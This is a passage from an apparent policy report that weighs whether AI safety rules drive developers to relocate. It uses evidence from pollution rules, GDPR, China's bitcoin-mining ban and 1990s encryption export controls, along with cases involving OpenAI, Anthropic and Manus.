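If the same rules apply to any model sold in the country, as the EU's do, moving saves the developer nothing, and giving up its customers there would cost it $12 billion of profit over the five years.

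| Rule | Choice | Cost escaped | Cost of moving | Lost sales and inputs | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On local training | Move everything | $5 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | No |
| On local training | Build the next data centre abroad | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| On local sales | Move everything | $0 | $8 billion | $2 billion | No |
| On local sales | Stop selling there | $5 billion | $0 | $12 billion | No |

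Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these answers. If the developer thought there was an even chance that the other country would immediately adopt the same rules, its expected saving from building there would fall to $1.5 billion, and it would build at home. A firm's size also matters, because some compliance costs are about the same for every firm. A small company that would have to spend $5 million on lawyers and tests to keep $3 million of profit would stop selling.

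### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the host government once the company has invested. His theory, the "obsolescing bargain", grew out of industries such as mining and oil. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises the theory by saying that the company's assets turn into hostages. A government that wants a copper mine may have to offer low taxes, because the company can still dig elsewhere. After digging, the company cannot move the mine, so the government can raise the taxes.

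The invented developer shows the same shift. The government could double the cost of its rules before the developer abandoned its existing data centres, but it would have to cut the current cost by a third to have a chance of attracting the next one. Companies know that a government can raise their costs once they have built, so they try to protect themselves before they invest, for example by relying on treaties that limit what the host government can change later.

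A data centre gives a government less leverage over its owner than a mine does, because chips lose value quickly. If $10 billion of chips lost a fifth of their original value each year, only $4 billion would be left after three years. The buildings and power connections last longer, but the developer would soon need to replace the chips, and could put the new ones elsewhere if the government had used its leverage harshly.

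### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies and governments around the world end up following EU rules. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) set out the conditions for it. The market must be large, and its officials must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of a product for each market.

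*Even Giants* (2022) argues that a large market gives a government only latent power, and that using this power requires "regulatory capacity", the ability to write, monitor and enforce rules. The EU has a large market, but its AI Office has few people working on AI safety.

Whether a developer can make separate versions for different markets depends on the safety practice. Filters and product features are easy to vary by country. For example, Anthropic sells the US government special models, and Apple removed an encryption feature in Britain alone. But a developer that serves the same model everywhere cannot protect its weights from theft in just one market, and the results of a test for dangerous abilities apply in every market. EU rules on security and testing are therefore more likely to change what developers do worldwide than EU rules on what a chatbot may say.

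Two years before the EU adopted its AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that companies would apply parts of the coming rules outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of them. California and New York have since passed laws that impose similar duties. These laws are weak evidence for the second prediction, because legislators could instead have copied the voluntary safety frameworks that the largest developers had already adopted.

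### Factories and banks

The best evidence on how regulation affects where firms operate comes from American air pollution rules. Since the 1970s, factories in counties with dirty air have faced stricter federal rules than similar factories in cleaner counties, so economists can compare the two. Between 1972 and 1987, the dirty-air counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the cleaner ones. The country as a whole lost fewer, because some of the work moved to cleaner counties.

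Some production also went abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the clean-air rules led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These firms were already multinational, which made expanding abroad relatively easy. Expanding abroad also does not necessarily mean closing plants at home.

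Hanna found that heavily regulated firms did not disproportionately increase their investment in developing countries, contrary to the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that polluters will move to poor countries with lax rules. Lower compliance costs evidently do not make up for bad roads, unreliable courts or distant customers.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2014 review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, found that stricter rules can reduce trade, jobs and new plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the effects are small compared with general trends in production. The true effects may be larger, because governments may go easy on industries they fear losing. Estimates of how state environmental rules affect foreign investment in the United States become larger when economists correct for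 this. The research also relies heavily on US counties because the data are convenient, a habit that IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* compares to "looking under the lamppost".

Money moves across borders more easily than factories do. The economists Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma studied bank flows from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Banks sent more money to countries with fewer banking rules but, as with factories, other conditions also mattered. The link was stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well.

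Business can also shift to firms outside a rule's reach without any firm moving. British regulators used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised, which let the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek compare banks between 1998 and 2007. Banks lent less when their requirements rose. British branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. A safety rule that covered only some AI developers could similarly lead customers to switch to the others.

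### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, and applies to companies that handle EU residents' data wherever they are based. Like the AI Act, it gives a company little reason to move its headquarters.

The EU's privacy law did affect where investors put their money. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared start-ups in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. The sample included 97,717 deals, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. After the law took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to US deals, and the amounts fell by 13%. The number of deals led by EU investors fell by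 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which replaced some of the lost money.

The comparison may exaggerate the damage. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals and investors switch five from Europe to America. Europe has lost only 5% of its deals, but it now has almost 10% fewer than America. But many American start-ups also had to obey the GDPR, which would make the measured gap too small. Jia and colleagues suggest that promising European start-ups may eventually move in search of funding, but they did not measure whether any had.

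In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, three of the same economists found much smaller effects after the EU enacted the law in 2016 than after its rules took effect two years later. Evidence from the months just after a government passes an AI law may therefore understate how strongly investors will eventually respond.

Many small products disappeared altogether. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built.

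Most of the apps that left had few users, as the inequality would predict. The drop in new apps was a greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. Janßen and colleagues estimated that this drop would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the law applied worldwide, leaving no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so Google's own policies are less likely to have caused the decline. But the Apple data cover only new apps, so we cannot tell from them how many apps left Google's store because of the law.

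The app results suggest that AI safety requirements would lead small companies to withdraw from the market, rather than large ones to relocate. A revenue threshold like California's avoids many of those withdrawals.

### Taxes and leading scientists

Research staff can relocate without moving any machines. Nobody has measured how they respond to AI safety rules, but economists have measured how inventors respond to taxes.

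Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson used patent records from 1976 to 2010 to follow "star scientists", the top 5% of American patent holders, as they moved between states. When after-tax pay in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of these scientists towards it rose by about 1.8% in the long run. That percentage applies to the number who move, and most scientists stay where they are in any given year.

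Scientists are more reluctant to leave their own country. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied the international moves of the top 1% of inventors since 1977. They estimated that a 1% fall in the share of income left after tax reduced the number of these inventors in a country by about 1% among foreigners, but only 0.03% among natives. If a country raised its top tax rate from 40% to 50%, inventors would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of about 17%. The country would lose roughly 17% of its foreign top inventors and 0.5% of its domestic ones.

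Patents are an imperfect guide to AI researchers, who often publish their work or keep it secret instead of patenting it. A safety rule also affects a researcher's pay much less directly than a tax does. The difference between foreign and domestic inventors still matters, because American AI laboratories employ many foreigners.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The reward is the same wherever the computer is, so a miner has no local customers to lose. Miners also need little besides machines and cheap electricity. Both *M* and *L* are therefore unusually small.

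*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that some Chinese bitcoin miners already moved every year, taking their machines to Sichuan in the rainy season for cheap hydroelectric power. In the dry season they moved to Xinjiang, where they used mainly coal power. During 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%.

Beijing announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining in May 2021 to control financial risk, according to Fortune (2021), and a ban followed in June. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that the worldwide computing power devoted to bitcoin fell by 38% in June. Reported mining in China dropped to zero in July and August.

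| Date | China's share | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 37.8% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced the figures up to 2022. The last two rows come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service that uses a different method (Hashrate Index, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025; Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026).

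China's reported share of zero was almost certainly wrong. In September 2021 it jumped to 22%, and Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) considered it unlikely that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many never stopped, but disguised their location through foreign internet connections during the summer and later felt safe enough to use local ones. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining, although neither had a significant mining industry.

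The Cambridge data have other weaknesses. They come from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that together covered between 32% and 38% of the network. China's share had also been falling for more than a year and a half before the ban, so the ban did not cause the whole decline.

Even so, a large part of the industry clearly did leave, and quickly. The network's computing power more than tripled between its low in late June and late December, when it was almost back to its level before the ban. Miners had shipped some machines abroad, and other countries had added new ones. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled between April and August 2021, to 18%. Miners who had moved there soon faced electricity shortages, higher taxes and the closure of unregistered operations, and by mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

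The simple model, in which a firm either complies or leaves, poorly explains the behaviour of the miners who stayed. Many Chinese miners broke the law in secret, using small scattered sites and electricity from outside the main grid, and five years later China was still the third-largest mining country. A frontier AI developer could not easily hide this way because its largest data centres use as much power as a city, but a small group running a stolen or downloaded AI model could.

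### American controls on encryption exports

During the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that it could keep reading foreign communications. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the foreign versions of web browsers such as Netscape Navigator were generally limited to 40 bits.

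The export controls also influenced what Americans could buy. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, and the Clinton administration used this to promote "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. This was much like the Brussels effect, except that a rule about foreign sales changed products at home.

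American companies complained that the controls were giving the market to foreign competitors. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to measure that competition. They posted requests on internet forums, searched the web and read trade magazines, then added what they found to a database that earlier researchers had kept since 1993. By May 1999 they had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

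Foreign companies used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and "no backdoors". Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues cite.

The survey showed that foreigners could buy strong encryption without American help, which badly weakened the case for the controls. It could not show that the controls had caused the foreign industry to grow, because the internet was booming and the number of foreign products would probably have risen anyway. Hoffman and colleagues did not systematically update their count of American products, so they could not tell whether foreign companies were catching up with American ones. They also counted products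 rather than sales, so a student's free program counted as much as a best-selling browser. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey. An earlier government study had found that American software still dominated world markets, although the controls were hurting its reputation.

The clearest sign of relocation in the survey is a brief remark that three American companies, PGP, RSA and Sun, had bought foreign expertise and left it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules. None of them had to move its headquarters.

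The government relented in January 2000 and largely replaced licences for commercial products with a review before sale and reports afterwards, though it kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and countries of concern (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 546 foreign products, fewer than in 1999. The two surveys used different search methods, so the drop does not show that the foreign industry shrank after the controls were relaxed. Foreign companies may never have depended on the controls, or the controls may have helped create competitors that then survived without them.

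### AI training, AI sales and AI researchers

Like bitcoin mining, AI training can be done far from customers. But a miner can run a few machines in a shed, while a developer training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, engineers to keep them working and, in most of the countries it would be likely to move to, an American export licence. Existing AI data centres are therefore more like polluting factories, which mostly stayed where they were when regulated.

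The factory evidence could still mislead us about AI because AI grows so much faster. If an industry grows by 3% a year and builds all its new plants abroad, about 6% of its capacity will be abroad after two years. If an AI developer doubles its computing capacity every year and builds all the new capacity abroad, 75% will be abroad after two years, even if it moves none of its existing chips. Governments should therefore track where developers plan to build, because they would notice the shift too late if they waited for data centres to close.

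Selling access to AI models is more like selling apps under the GDPR, because the rules depend on where the customer is. The economic model and the data therefore both suggest that large companies will usually stay and some small ones will withdraw. The inequality leaves out the loss of investment shown in the venture figures. American investors pulled back from European start-ups even though moving would not have freed those start-ups from the law. Uncertainty about what the law required probably explains part of this pullback, and clear rules would reduce it.

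Encryption is the better comparison for models that anyone can download. A US ban on releasing such a model would achieve little if a Chinese company had already published an equally capable one, even if no American developer moved abroad. The comparison is weaker for the most advanced models, because a few good programmers could write an encryption program, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power.

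Researchers are probably the easiest part of a developer to move, particularly those who have already moved abroad for work. Rules on testing or security give them little reason to leave, since their pay and visas stay the same. They have a much stronger reason to leave under an order like the one in June, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working with its newest models.

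## What AI developers have said and done about leaving

AI developers have warned since 2023 that regulation might drive them away. In the best-known cases they withheld products, or talked about moving and then stayed. No frontier developer in those cases moved its headquarters, research staff or training to escape a safety rule. But the record is short, because California's and the EU's safety duties could not be enforced until 2026.

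| Date | Rule at issue | What OpenAI said or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italian order under EU privacy law | Switched off ChatGPT in Italy | It made changes and returned after four weeks |
| May 2023 | Draft of the EU's AI Act | Said it might cease operating in Europe | It retracted the remark two days later |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
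| September 2025 | California charity law | Reportedly discussed leaving the state | It promised to stay |

### Italy and the EU in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated a possible breach. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). It restored the service on April 28, two days before the deadline for meeting the regulator's conditions, as Fortune (2023) reported.

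OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to see and added an age check for new Italian users. It also gave people throughout the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that users could ask OpenAI to erase inaccurate information about them. OpenAI got its Italian users back before it had done the harder work of keeping out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent. The Garante gave it until September 30 to install a system for this.

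OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante could threaten it with little more than the loss of Italian users. That threat was enough to make OpenAI add new forms and notices, which were inexpensive. It might not have been enough to make OpenAI retrain a model or postpone one for months.

The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. DeepSeek answered its questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but such an order puts little pressure on a developer willing to give up the market.

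On May 24, 2023, less than a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy, Sam Altman told reporters that the EU's draft AI Act would be "overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", as ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* reported. By that Friday, Altman was writing that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. An observer quoted by Daily Sabah (2023) thought OpenAI was unlikely to leave because the EU was "economically too important".

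Altman was threatening to withdraw from the EU market rather than relocate, since OpenAI had almost nothing there to move. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and later signed the EU's code of practice. The threat could still have helped the company if it made lawmakers more cautious. They reserved the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, but France and Germany had also pressed for lighter rules, so Altman may have made no difference.

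### Warnings about leaving California

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on August 21, 2024, that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would leave. It also cited a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in California.

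According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the claim that companies would flee a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill covered any company offering services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. A developer could have avoided the bill by refusing to serve the state, but it would have lost nearly 40 million potential customers. Researchers might have left for other reasons, such as expecting the bill to slow their work, but OpenAI did not estimate how many would.

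Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". Because the bill never became law, nobody knows whether OpenAI's prediction was right. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law is much milder than SB 1047, so their staying does not show that the prediction was wrong.

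OpenAI's letter argued for federal rules instead of state ones. This argument is reasonable if companies move to avoid regulation, because a company can move to Texas far more easily than to Singapore.

A year later, OpenAI was in a different dispute with California over its plan to restructure. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives had discussed leaving the state as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). Leaving would have done little to help OpenAI escape California's charity law, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. Attorney General Bonta still got a promise about the headquarters into the October agreement.

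Headquarters sometimes move for political reasons. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the social network X from California to Texas because of a state law on whether schools must tell parents about a child's gender identity. The law had nothing to do with rockets or AI and cost neither company anything, so a calculation of compliance costs would not have predicted the move. A founder with firm control of a company can act on political feelings more easily than executives who answer to other shareholders.

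### Products withheld from Europe

Technology companies have often released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere.

| Product | First wide release | Release in the EU | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
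| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

These cases are delays and market withdrawals, like Apple's removal of an encryption feature in Britain. Meta kept its European headquarters in Dublin and its AI laboratory in Paris while it denied Europeans a licence for its image models. Its Paris researchers could keep working there, although other companies in France could not lawfully use those models.

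The delays lasted between two months and a year and a half, long enough to annoy users and give competitors an opening, which is partly why companies publicize them so heavily. Some of the lag may also have had causes unrelated to regulation, such as translation or a shortage of computing power, but companies have reason to blame regulators for that too.

These disputes were all about privacy or competition, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. If a privacy regulator objects to the data a developer used for training, the developer can avoid the problem by keeping the product out of Europe. A rule on securing model weights gives a developer less reason to stay out, because the developer cannot secure its weights for one market alone.

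### Foreign invitations to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave other governments a chance to recruit a frontier developer. Their invitations were unusual because Anthropic was under pressure to loosen its safeguards, and some of those governments admired it for refusing.

In March 2026 a German Social Democrat called Anthropic's US defence dispute a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to bring the company to Europe, DW's *AI* (2026) reported. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic praising its "approach to safety and governance", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. The British government made proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a second stock listing there (Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026)), but a person familiar with the talks thought the listing unlikely, PYMNTS reported.

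After the June export order, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission in a letter to explore hosting Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). Pröll conceded that people would doubt it was possible. Their doubt was reasonable, because Anthropic would have needed an American licence to bring the weights of its newest models.

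Anthropic expanded in London but did not move there. It took space for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI opened its first permanent British office around the same time. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. "It's all about talent", said an executive at British Land, a property company that profits when such tenants arrive. His explanation is believable despite his company's interest, because Google's main AI laboratory began in London and many researchers live there.

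Anthropic's other decisions don't look like preparations to leave either:

- It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in New York in November. While preparing to do so, it appointed the investment platform RetailBook to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*.
- It agreed in August to pay the British company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing, but the computers will be in West Virginia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*.
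- In September it announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Petersen (2026), in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*).
- In October it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and testing models. It did not say how many people would work there, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, noted.

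The Nscale deal matters most for relocation. A foreign supplier's computers can still be in the United States, and the American government could regulate a data centre in West Virginia whoever owned it. The offices could matter more in the long run. A developer with 800 people in London could gradually shift research there by hiring in London instead of San Francisco, without announcing a move.

Immigration policy might push Anthropic toward leaving sooner than safety rules would. The company warned investors in October that its views on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). The government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreigners, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Companies list many unlikely risks in their warnings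 to investors to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a researcher who lost a visa would have to work abroad, whatever the employer wanted.

### Foreign customers after the June shutdown

Customers can stop using a country's AI developers even if those developers stay. The June order cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 at once, and Washington told Britain it had "zero chance" of an exemption, according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

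Much of the attention turned to Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Fortune (2026)). Open-weight models offer another kind of protection, because no government can remotely switch off a copy already on a customer's own computers.

Politicians' alarm is weak evidence that businesses changed suppliers. The EU had launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology earlier in June, before the order. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was about $17 billion, so customers did not leave in large numbers. But that total does not separate foreign from American customers. Some foreign customers may also have kept Claude while adding a second supplier, so they could leave much faster after another shutdown.

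### Manus

The clearest case of an AI company changing countries is Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Manus was not a frontier developer and was not leaving to avoid a safety rule, but its case matters because the Chinese government later stopped it from completing its exit.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved to Singapore, and it laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that a likely motive was the American rules that largely bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI. The US Treasury was reportedly examining an investment in Manus by the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singaporean company could also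 buy advanced chips more easily.

Meta bought Manus in late December for about $2 billion and said it would close what remained of Manus in China. On January 8 China's commerce ministry announced that it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)). Officials called two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale.

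Meta said its purchase of Manus had been lawful, but gave the company up. By June the original investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete all the data they had created since the sale. It was independent again in September, under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). By October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described it as competing with Chinese rivals again.

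The Chinese government could do this after Manus had moved its offices because the founders were still Chinese citizens and the company had developed its technology in China. It didn't need Singapore's help once the founders were in Beijing. But it let Manus operate from Singapore for about five months and intervened only after an American company bought it. So the case is better evidence that a state can block a sale than that it can stop a company from leaving.

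The United States could copy only part of this. Export controls give it strong power over model weights and advanced chips, as Anthropic discovered in June. But American officials generally cannot keep a company's founders in the country just because they dislike a deal. They could use their power to review foreign investment to block a foreign buyer from acquiring an American developer, but not to stop the developer from opening a laboratory in London.

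Stopping companies from leaving can also backfire. Gordon points out that Chinese founders may now start their companies abroad, where Beijing would have less power over them. The same could happen in the United States if founders expected the government to forbid them to leave. A government would rarely notice this loss, because a company founded in Singapore isn't counted as having moved there.

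### What companies tell surveys

In late 2022, while EU lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act, the German AI initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU. Half thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% (about 18 companies) said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. That figure combines both options, so the share considering a move might have been much smaller.

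"Considering" a move also takes little commitment, and the start-ups were reacting to rules that did not yet exist. At least a third expected the Act to class their systems as high-risk, which would bring the strictest duties, whereas the European Commission had predicted 5–15%. Some may therefore have been considering a move to avoid duties that would not have applied to them. Start-ups that worry about a law are also more likely to answer a survey about it.

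Financial firms moved fewer jobs out of Britain after the Brexit vote than they had predicted. Leaving the EU's single market meant that banks in London would lose their automatic right to serve EU customers. In 2016 large financial firms expected to move about 12,500 jobs to the EU, according to the accounting firm EY, which tracked their announcements. By early 2022 EY's count was about 7,000, or 56% of the forecast. These firms had a much stronger legal reason to move than any AI safety rule has yet given a developer.

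Companies that want a weaker law also have a reason to exaggerate how likely they are to leave. But a developer that is seriously planning to leave may keep quiet to avoid alarming its staff or prompting the government to stop it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one that hid such plans could matter more than all the start-ups in a survey.
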